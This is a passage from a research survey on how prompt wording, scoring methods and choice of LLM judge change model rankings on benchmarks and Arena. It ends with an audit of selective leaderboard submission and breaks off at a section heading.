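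Layouts that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the models' ranking changed too. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a different layout 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 test items, so the choice of items doesn't explain most of the reversals.

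Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, had GPT-3.5 reword whole instructions for 25 tasks, checked the results by hand, and kept roughly 200 versions per task. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by an average of 28% and raised a larger Flan-T5 model's by 46%.

On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two versions of the instructions produced rankings that disagreed on more pairs of models than they agreed on (a negative Kendall's tau). But 200 versions make 19,900 pairs, and each score came from only 100 test items, so the disagreement in the worst pair is partly due to luck. Agreement across all the versions is more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1 (Kendall's *W*), it ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as finding rhymes, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder tasks. The prompts for the harder tasks included an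 example of the expected answer format, which may be one reason the rankings agreed more.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, varied the format of MMLU for 11 models. When they replaced the letters A to D with other symbols, tau with the original ranking was 0.69 or 0.73, depending on the symbols. When they moved every correct answer to position A, Llama 2 7B rose from last place, with 41.8%, to first, with 66.4%. When they moved every correct answer to D, it scored 23.4%. Small changes to the instructions, such as writing "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", left tau above 0.9. (The paper describes these figures as rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but recalculating them from its accuracy scores gives ordinary values of tau.)

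Testing every model on many wordings of a prompt takes a lot of compute. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced PromptEval, which uses a limited number of evaluations to estimate the distribution of a model's scores across 100 or more wordings. An evaluator can then report a median or a low percentile instead of the score from one wording. The project also released MMLU results for 15 open-source models, each tested with 100 wordings.

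### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

These early experiments relied heavily on rigid scoring. Some marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched the answer key, so a model that replied "Paris, France" would get no credit if the key had "Paris". Others compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the permitted options, instead of scoring a written answer.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this kind of rigid scoring creates much of the apparent sensitivity to wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates (instructions with a gap for the question), and compared rigid scoring with an LLM judge that was given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates.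 The standard deviation was 28 points under rigid scoring and 0.5 points with the judge.

The rankings became more stable too. The next table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two templates. Like Kendall's tau, it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, but it is based on how many places each model moves between the two rankings. Each row uses the same models for both methods, seven for MATH and four for the others.

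| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH was stable even without a judge because its scoring software recognises equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5.

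Better scoring doesn't remove all the sensitivity. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation was still only 0.50 among the four open-weight models. It was 0.90 with all seven models, probably because the three commercial ones were well ahead and wide gaps are hard to reverse. People also checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA questions in all 12 templates. On 48% of the questions, the model was right in some templates and wrong in others. Its average score can stay steady despite this, because when the template changes, the questions it starts getting wrong are offset by others it starts getting right.

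Changing the judge's own instructions can also change the rankings. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average tau of only 0.18 between rankings of four models on a reading test when the judge's prompt was reworded.

### Newer tests of wording

Two larger studies seem to disagree about how much wording matters. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions, and tested 34 models. Most models' scores fell, but tau between the new and original rankings stayed above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made small changes to prompts, such as typos, extra spaces and added quotation marks. A single type of change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

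The two results conflict less than they seem to. A single swap between neighbouring models counts towards the 63%. The models Lunardi and colleagues tested also had a wide range of accuracy, from 24%, about chance level, to 87%, so most pairs were far apart. Even so, a tau of 0.9 would allow 28 of the 561 pairs to change order.

The studies also applied their changes differently. Lunardi and colleagues picked one of each question's wordings at random, so wordings that helped a model and wordings that hurt it largely cancelled out over thousands of questions. Romanou and colleagues applied the same type of change to every question, so a model that handled it badly lost points throughout the test.

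Rankings change most when a new format lowers some models' scores much more than others'. Typos and other word-level changes lowered the six models' scores by similar amounts, and the most harmful one lowered them by 7.1 to 9.4 points. Padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks or blank lines lowered them by 5.4 to 21.6 points. Paraphrasing lowered them by at most 1.2 points on average. For prompts without worked examples, the Spearman correlation with the original ranking was 0.63 to 0.67 after padding with quotation marks or blank lines, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation.

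Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two commercial models from 2025, were also sensitive to wording. The most harmful word-level change lowered their scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points, and the most harmful paraphrase by 0.4 and 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have been more robust at a higher setting. When Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss across three word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Romanou and colleagues left both models out of their ranking comparison, so the 63% doesn't measure how much wording affects the top of a current leaderboard.

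A model can also handle one type of rewording well and another badly. *FormInv* (2026) ranks nine models by how often they fail when a mathematics problem is reworded. When the rewording changed the order of a comparison, GPT-4o tied for first and Claude Sonnet came seventh. When it spelled out a definition, Claude Sonnet came third and GPT-4o seventh. Some of the sets of reworded problems are small, and the most extreme reversals involve two sets with only 24 and 26 items.

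Evaluators can also give each model the prompt that suits it best. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) did this with six models and five prompting methods. The rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks, although o3 Mini remained first overall. Such a ranking is useful to developers who will tune their prompts, but less useful to those whose users write the prompts.

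Some studies rank prompts for a single model instead of ranking models. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, compared 20 prompts for one model at a time on several random samples of questions. With 200 mathematics problems per sample, the prompt rankings for Mistral 7B were similar between two samples, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.88, but the same prompt came first in both only 20% of the time. This matters to someone choosing a prompt for a model they already use, but it doesn't show whether another model would overtake that one, because a better prompt may help both models equally.

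### Changing the questions on MMLU

Neuhof and Benjamini used the PromptEval data to compare how wordings and subjects affect the ranks of the same 15 models. The ranks were firm when they treated the 100 wordings as the units of data, but overlapped when they treated the 57 subjects as the units. An invented example shows how the same average gap between models can give both results.

Suppose model A leads model B by 2 points over all 570,000 answers, and the two models get different results on 20% of them. The standard error of the lead is *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of units and *s* is the standard deviation of A's lead across units.

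| Unit | *n* | *s* | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 570,000 | 44.7 points | 0.06 points | 1.9 to 2.1 points |
| One wording, averaged over all questions | 100 | 1 point | 0.10 points | 1.8 to 2.2 points |
| One subject, averaged over its questions and wordings | 57 | 8 points | 1.06 points | −0.1 to 4.1 points |

The interval is widest for subjects because A's lead varies far more between subjects than between wordings. With 57 wordings instead of 100, the standard error would still be only 0.13 points.

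Some of the variation between subjects is due to chance in which questions were chosen, since each subject has only 100. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore also looked within two subjects, where they could compare the effects of varying the 100 questions and varying 100 wordings. Again, changing the questions made the ranks less certain than changing the wordings did. One model was clearly the best at clinical knowledge, while the 15 models were almost indistinguishable on virology.

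By the paper's criterion, 27 of the 57 subjects were uninformative, meaning that at least 14 of the 15 models could have ranked in the top three. The models may still differ in how much they know about those subjects, because a gap of several points is easy to miss with 100 questions.

Wording has a larger effect on a leaderboard that uses only one wording of each question. In the example, the lead measured with a single wording has a standard deviation of 1 point, ten times the standard error of the average. A 2-point lead would remain in about 98% of wordings, but a half-point lead would reverse in about 31%.

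Many of the firm ranks also depended on small gaps between models. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted one model as better only if its lead was significantly greater than two percentage points, the rank intervals overlapped for all three units. Subjects still caused more uncertainty than wordings.

### Rankings that depend on the prompt

Arena's users choose their own questions, so its prompts vary in length and topic. Avelar Menendez and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model by letting each model's strength depend on the prompt:

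*θᵢ*(*x*) = *β*₀*ᵢ* + *xβᵢ*.

Here *x* is a feature of the prompt, such as its length. *β*₀*ᵢ* is the strength of model *i* when *x* is zero, and *βᵢ* is the change in strength for each unit of *x*. If two models have different values of *βᵢ*, their strengths plotted against *x* are lines with different slopes, and their order reverses where the lines cross.

They applied this to five models in a set of about 55,000 Arena votes and measured length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows some of the models' 95% rank intervals, which are simultaneous across the five models at each length.

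| Length in tokens | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2.1 | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–87 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 |
| 131–239 | 1 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 2–5 |
| 470–973 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| 1,127 or more | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |

The estimated order changes as prompts get longer, but the intervals don't show conclusively that any two models swap places. No two models had significantly different slopes, so the votes are consistent with the same order at every length.

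The intervals widen because an error in a slope matters more as the prompt gets longer. Suppose A leads B by 100 points at length zero, with a standard error of 10, and the lead shrinks by 0.05 points per token, with a standard error of 0.05. If the two errors are independent, the lead at 100 tokens is 95 points with a standard error of 11. At 1,000 tokens it is 50 points with a standard error of 51, and either model could be ahead. The wide intervals for long prompts therefore show that the data can't order the models, not that the models are equally good.

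The evidence that topic reorders models is stronger. It comes from the ranking mentioned earlier of ten models on ten kinds of prompt, which used part of a separate set of about 140,000 votes. A prompt can have any of ten tags, such as code, mathematics or creativity, and each tag raises or lowers a model's strength by a fixed amount. Qwen-Max ranked first on prompts tagged only as code, with an interval of 1–4, and last on prompts tagged only as asking for something specific, with an interval of 6–10.

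Avelar Menendez and colleagues also combined tags to represent complex coding tasks and creative tasks. Grok 4 ranked last on the coding tasks and first on the creative ones, and the interval for each rank contained only that rank. Qwen-Max ranked second on the coding tasks (interval 1–3) and ninth on the creative ones (4–10).

These intervals are marginal, so the earlier caution about picking out striking results also applies. The results for combined tags also assume that the tags' effects are additive. Grok 4 ranked fifth on prompts tagged only as code, and its last place on complex coding tasks comes from adding the effects of five other tags.

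### Which change moves ranks more

Changing the questions usually moves ranks more than rewording them, as long as the scoring accepts any correct answer and the ranking averages over several wordings. Neuhof and Benjamini provide the most direct evidence, because they varied both the questions and their wording on the same models. The Arena results by topic also suggest this, but they don't test rewording. Wording can matter more when a leaderboard puts every question in the same template and scores the answers rigidly, especially if the models' scores are close or the models differ in how well they handle the format.

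An evaluator can reduce the effect of wording at almost no cost by choosing a template at random for each question and using that template for every model. Suppose the budget allows 1,000 answers per model, and A and B differ as in the MMLU example. With 1,000 questions in a single template, the standard error of the gap is about 1.7 points. With each question in one of 100 templates, it falls to about 1.4. Asking only ten questions in all 100 templates would give a much larger standard error, about 14 points if the wording rarely affects which model gets a question right. These figures apply to new questions from the same mix of subjects, so an evaluator who wants the ranking to hold for other subjects has to test more subjects.

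## Experiments that change or repeat the judge

Researchers test how much a ranking depends on the judge by giving the same answers to a different judge, or to the same judge again.

### Agreement on verdicts and agreement on rankings

Cohen's kappa measures how often two judges give the same verdict, after allowing for chance:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

Here *pₒ* is the share of battles on which the judges agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree if each assigned its verdicts at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

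Kappa alone doesn't determine whether a judge ranks models correctly. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 55% of battles, and two LLM judges compare the same answers.

| | Noisy judge | One-sided judge |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with people | 30% of battles, at random | 10% of battles, all of which A had won |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| A's win rate | 52% | 45% |
| Model in the lead | A | B |

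The noisy judge gives 30% of A's wins to B and 30% of B's wins to A. Most of these errors cancel, so A's win rate moves towards 50% but stays above it. The one-sided judge makes a third as many errors, but all of them lower A's win rate.

More verdicts would help with the noisy judge, but with the one-sided judge they would only make the wrong order look more certain. It takes about 2,400 verdicts to distinguish a 52% win rate from 50%, and about 380 to distinguish 55% from 50%.

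### Five judges on the same battles

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five LLM judges on 4,000 human-voted Arena battles from 2025, involving nine models. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice, in both orders, without the models' names. If it chose the same model both times, that model won. Otherwise the battle counted as a tie.

| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Pairs of models reversed, out of 36 |
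|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The median kappa was 0.22. Sonnet 5.5, which had that value, agreed with the voter on roughly 64% of the battles in which it picked a winner. Kappa could not have reached 1, because Han and Kim left out battles that voters had called ties but allowed the judges to call ties. Haiku called a tie in 17.5% of battles, which limits its kappa to about 0.70 even if all its other verdicts matched the voters'.

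Before collecting the results, Han and Kim predicted that the median tau would be above 0.8. It was 0.67, or 0.78 without Luna. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its poor result may reflect that setting more than the model.

The human ranking is also uncertain. Voters had a statistically significant preference in only 23 of the 33 pairs of models they compared, so a new sample of votes could reorder some of the other 10 pairs. Even an ideal judge might therefore have a tau below 1. Nine models are also too few to tell from tau whether a judge's errors are one-sided. Each judge's tau was within the range that random errors would produce at its rate of agreement.

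The two larger Claude models matched the voters less well than Haiku, the smallest, did. They might give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but Han and Kim didn't test this.

For some judges, a small sample of verdicts was enough to reproduce the human preference. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts for each of the 23 pairs in which one model won at least 60% of the human vote. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the human preference with 25 verdicts on 22 pairs, while on eight pairs it took 50 or more human votes to do the same. A judge applies much the same standards to every battle, whereas votes come from many people with different tastes. But Sonnet, Opus and Luna never reliably matched the human preference on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, even with the largest samples available.

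### One vote as the reference

When a judge disagrees with a voter, the voter may be wrong. Han and Kim looked at 2,351 battles in which Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner. All three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of them, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent.

Shared bias could explain this, but so could careless or unusual votes. If 15% of votes went to an answer that nearly everyone else would consider worse, three perfect judges would all disagree with those same votes. Collecting several votes on each pair of answers, instead of one, could distinguish the two explanations by showing whether other people agree with the original voter or with the judges.

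Averaging over battles removes much of the voter noise. Among the 23 pairs of models with a significant human preference, all three judges were wrong about only one. This suggests that voter noise accounts for much of the shared disagreement.

### Running the same judge again

Evaluators often fix a judge's version and set its temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word, but *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) shows that this isn't enough to make its verdicts repeatable. Ayyagari gave the same answers from ten models to four judges, ten times each. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judges compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model.

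Ayyagari measures instability by the flip rate, the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts on the same answers. If a judge prefers the model in seven runs and the baseline in three, 21 of the 45 pairs differ, so the flip rate is 47%. The table gives the average over all comparisons. Its last two columns show how often the set of models in the top three or top five changed between two runs on Arena-Hard. The ranges allow for exact ties.

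| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Top three changed | Top five changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 0% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 51–62% | 38% |

Across repeated runs, Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On those comparisons, about 40% of the pairs of runs gave different verdicts. The likely causes are technical, such as rounding differences that depend on which other requests a server is handling, but Ayyagari didn't isolate them.

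A judge's flip rate is a poor guide to how stable its ranking is. Gemini's flips largely cancelled out over 500 prompts, and its top three and top five models were the same in every run. Haiku flipped far less often, but its top five kept changing because two models were almost tied for fifth place. All four judges kept the same model in first place throughout.

Haiku's very low flip rate may not hold elsewhere. Ayyagari didn't prevent the server from reusing stored answers, so it may have done so and hidden some flips. In Han and Kim's study, the same version of Haiku, also at temperature zero, gave the same result in all three runs on 94% of 500 battles, which implies that about 4% of pairs of runs differed. But each of these results combined two verdicts, and the prompts and output format also differed from Ayyagari's, so stored answers are only one possible explanation for the gap between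 the studies.

### Why reruns matter less than prompts

Ayyagari then used the bootstrap to compare the effect of rerunning the judge with the effect of drawing new prompts. The ten models form nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking. He counted a pair as unresolved if its order held in fewer than 95% of the redraws.

| Judge, on Arena-Hard | Unresolved with new prompts only | Unresolved with reruns only | Unresolved with both |
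|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Reruns alone leave three or four pairs unresolved, but new prompts would leave most of these unresolved anyway. A rough calculation shows why. If each of Gemini's flips is between a win and a loss, a flip rate of 4.94% gives a single verdict a variance of about 0.025. Over 500 prompts, this adds a standard error of about 1 percentage point to the gap between two models. If the two models get different results against the baseline on 20% of prompts (an invented figure), prompt sampling gives the gap a standard error of 2 points. Variances add, so the combined standard error is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 points.

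An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore usually learns more from judging new prompts than from judging the same ones again. Ayyagari still recommends at least five runs per judge. A few reruns can show whether a particular judge is unusually unstable, and they help when no more prompts are available.

### Why some rankings survive a new judge

Changing the judge affected the rankings more than rerunning the same judge. On Arena-Hard, two rankings by the same judge had an average tau of 0.90 to 0.98, and tau between different judges was often lower.

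| Judges compared | Tau on Arena-Hard | Pairs reversed, out of 45 | Tau on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 5 | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 8 | 0.96 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 10 | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 13 | not completed |

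The lowest value, 0.42, is not statistically different from zero with only ten models. A length limit cut off at least about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and the judges may have treated unfinished answers differently. The limit barely affected AlpacaEval, which may be one reason the judges agreed more there.

Ayyagari also checked 15 orderings that most people would expect, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. For example, both Sonnet judges ranked Claude Opus 4.1 above the newer Opus 4.5 on Arena-Hard. This test is strict, since one contrary result in ten counts as a failure. Ten of the 15 orderings held in a majority of each judge's runs.

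Other studies have found both more and less agreement. *JuStRank* (Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 combinations of a judge model and a way of asking for its verdict. The best combinations ranked 63 models much as people did, with a tau above 0.8. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), which uses university-level exam questions, reports stable rankings and a judge that agrees with human experts about 90% of the time. By contrast, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) had advertising professionals compare marketing ideas and found only weak agreement between their ranking and those of LLM judges.

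Part of the difference comes from how far apart the models are. In *Creativity Benchmark*, the best model beat the worst only about 61% of the time, a lead of about 78 points on Arena's scale. Suppose a judge's tastes raise or lower each model's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the models are spread evenly over 78 points, the judge's ranking would have an expected tau of about 0.42 with the human ranking, even with unlimited verdicts. The expected tau would rise to about 0.89 if the models were spread over 600 points.

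The task also matters, because exam questions usually have a correct answer that a judge can check, while people who are equally good at marketing may prefer different slogans. Han and Kim's five judges all compared the same answers from the same nine models, yet tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, so that difference came from the judges and their settings, not from the spread or the task.

The judge also affects the scores themselves. On MT-Bench, where the judge marks answers out of ten, the same answers averaged 9.58 with Gemini as the judge and 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6. MT-Bench scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same judge.

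### Answer order and style

Some judges favour the answer they see first, and others the one they see second. In Han and Kim's study, swapping the two answers changed the verdict in 11% to 21% of battles, depending on the judge. Some of these verdicts would have changed even if the judge had been rerun without a swap.

The harm position bias does to a ranking depends on how the evaluator arranges the answers. If each model appears first about half the time, the bias mostly adds noise. If one model appears first more often than the others, it gains an unfair advantage. Ayyagari always put the baseline's answer first, so a preference for that position would lower all ten models' win rates but probably leave most of their order intact. In a smaller test, he swapped the answers of two Gemini models on 80 prompts. The same model won either way, but it was clearly stronger, and position is more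 likely to change the result when two models are close.

A very consistent judge can still have a strong position bias. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in two judges in commercial use. Their test–retest reliability was above 0.95 (where 1 is perfect), but their position bias was above 0.10, which the paper classifies as severe. Researchers can detect this bias by swapping the answers, but not by rerunning the judge with the answers in the same order.

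Formatting may matter more than the order of the answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik) tested five judge models from four companies and found a position bias of at most 0.04. Style bias, usually a preference for formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Replacing one judge with another could therefore help concise models and hurt wordy ones, even if both judges assessed the content equally well.

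Soumik also tried nine ways of reducing these biases. The best one raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference verdicts by 11.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, reached 71.0% agreement with the same method, slightly more than Sonnet's 69.5%. Arena's style control has a similar purpose for human votes, but it adjusts the scores afterwards instead of changing how the judge works.

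### Judges that prefer their own answers

Many models rate their own answers more highly than other judges do, a bias called self-preference. It is hard to measure because a model's answers may actually be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers of equal quality, so an unbiased judge should choose its own about half the time. Among the 20 models they tested, stronger ones often had more self-preference. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, instead used a statistical method to separate the bias from real differences in quality.

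Arena measured AI judges against its own voters in *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published in September 2026. Twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from that year, including some that contained the judge's own answer. The models chose their own answers 70% more often than people did. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, the model would choose them in 68%. Han and Kim, who summarise the analysis, add that most of the judges also favoured models from the same family. The judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

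Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that many measurements count poor judgement as self-preference. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong may, as the judge, pick its own answer over another model's correct one because it cannot identify the correct answer. In that case, it would be just as likely to pick the same mistake by another model. They therefore take questions that the judge gets wrong and compare how often it picks its own answers with how often it picks another model's wrong answers. If it picks its own 60% of the time and the other model's 45% of the time (invented figures), only the 15-point difference counts as self-preference. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant with this baseline.

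The cause matters for repairing the judge: disguising who wrote an answer might reduce self-preference, but it won't help a judge that doesn't know the correct answer. The cause matters less for the ranking, because a judge that accepts its own mistakes will also accept them from similar models and rank those models too high, whatever the cause. Arena's 70% figure can't separate the causes, since it compares the judges with people and not with other equally capable judges.

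Han and Kim measured how much each judge favoured each company's models, compared with the human voters. A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so +10 points means the company's models scored 10 percentage points higher with the judge than with people.

| Judge | Anthropic's models | Google's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10 points | +8 points | −2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7 points | +9 points | 0 points |
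| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10 points | +13 points | +10 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | +25 points | −11 points | −7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11 points | +16 points | +13 points |

For evenly matched models, 10 percentage points is about 70 points on Arena's scale, ten times the gap between first and second place. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth.

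Judges favouring their own company's models doesn't explain the whole pattern. Anthropic's Haiku marked down Anthropic models, and OpenAI's Luna favoured them more than any Anthropic judge did. All five judges also rated the models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than people did. Barring judges from battles that involve their own company's models would therefore leave much of the bias in place, and would have removed 31% to 63% of Han and Kim's battles.

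### Checking one judge with another

Without human votes, an evaluator might check a judge's conclusion against that of a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs of models with a significant human preference, using the three cheapest judges. They counted a judge's preference as a conclusion only if it was significant.

| Judge or judges | Conclusions reached, out of 23 | Conclusions that matched the human votes |
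|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, 80% of one judge's conclusions were correct, compared with 90% when two judges agreed. All of this improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree didn't improve accuracy, because they reached the same 23 conclusions, including one that was wrong. Requiring either of them to agree with Luna left 15 of the 23 comparisons without a conclusion, and the remaining conclusions were no more accurate than Haiku's or Flash-Lite's alone.

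An evaluator without human votes would see two judges from different companies agree in every case and couldn't tell whether the second had added anything. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least one judge is wrong, although not which one.

### Panels of judges

A panel takes this further by letting several judges vote. If judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that judges' errors were strongly correlated on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and that the best single judge did at least as well as the panel. Nine judges carry as much information as two independent ones if their errors have a correlation of about 0.44, by the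 formula given earlier for several votes from one user.

In Han and Kim's study, the majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78 with the human ranking, while Haiku and Flash-Lite each had 0.89 alone. A panel reduces a bias only if other members don't share it, and three of the five judges favoured Anthropic's models, so the majority would often have favoured them too.

*Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues) proposes having the ranked models judge one another, to avoid the bias of relying on one or a few judges. If every model favoured itself equally, each would get the same boost and the order would barely change. But a company with many models on the panel could benefit if those models favoured each other.

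A small sample of human votes is often a better check than another judge. Luna agreed with voters on about 54% of the battles in which it picked a winner, and Flash-Lite on about 70%. Around 140 human votes would detect a gap that large 80% of the time. Distinguishing a judge with 64% agreement from one with 70% would take nearly 1,000 votes, so you can use a small sample to rule out a poor judge, but not to choose reliably between two decent ones.

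### How many human labels a judge can save

Human labels can also correct a judge's bias. The judge scores every answer, and people score a random sample of them. The evaluator then subtracts the average difference between the judge's and the human scores on that sample from the judge's overall average. If *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores, *n* human labels used this way can give an estimate as precise as up to *n*/(1 − *r*²) human labels alone, assuming the judge's verdicts cost nothing.

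Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, that the correction can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is evaluating.

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right, and a judge has to mark each answer right or wrong.

| Judge's accuracy | Its errors | *r*² | What 100 human labels are worth |
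|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | half of them accept wrong answers, half reject right ones | 0.14 | 116 labels |
| 80% | all of them reject right answers | 0.375 | 160 labels |
| 95% | all of them reject right answers | 0.75 | 400 labels |

The second row is the best case for a judge that is only as accurate as the model. As both approach 100% accuracy, the value of 100 labels in that case approaches 200, which is the limit in the proof.

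The limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no judge more accurate than they are. It matters less when the judge has extra help, such as an answer key, which can make it much more accurate than the model it is marking. Hua and colleagues used a judge with an answer key to test prompt wordings.

Without the correction, a ranking needs no human labels but keeps the judge's bias. Dorner and colleagues show that this bias can change the order of models even when the judge is very accurate, as with the one-sided judge at the start of this section. New models have few human votes at first, so Arena's AutoEval, introduced in July 2026, uses automatic scores until enough people have voted.

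## Audits of selective submission to live leaderboards

Developers can influence a ranking by privately testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best result. The most detailed audit of this practice, known as selective submission, is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which researchers from Cohere, the Allen Institute for AI and several universities presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It examined Arena, which disputed many of the paper's claims. The researchers acknowledge that Cohere's models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of these models seemed to appear in few battles.

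### Counting the private variants

Arena leaves battles with unreleased models out of the data it publishes, so the researchers had to find these models themselves. From January to March 2025, they ran a program that visited the site about 150 times a day and prompted the anonymous models for their identities. Arena filters out such battles, so the program should not have affected the rankings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. It also found 16 from Meta on Arena's separate image leaderboard, and none from university laboratories. These counts are approximate because models did not reliably name their makers. One of Meta's 27 variants named its maker 73 times, but two others did so only once each, and 14 models never revealed theirs. The three months studied covered the run-up to Meta's release of Llama 4, so Meta may test fewer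 variants at other times.

Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as its system could handle, and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said it had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The researchers say Cohere had never tested private variants before their experiments.

The audit shows that some developers used private testing much more than others, but not that Arena denied it to anyone. However, Arena promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every developer to test several variants, which suggests that the rules in early 2025 did not make this clear.

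### The Llama 4 episode

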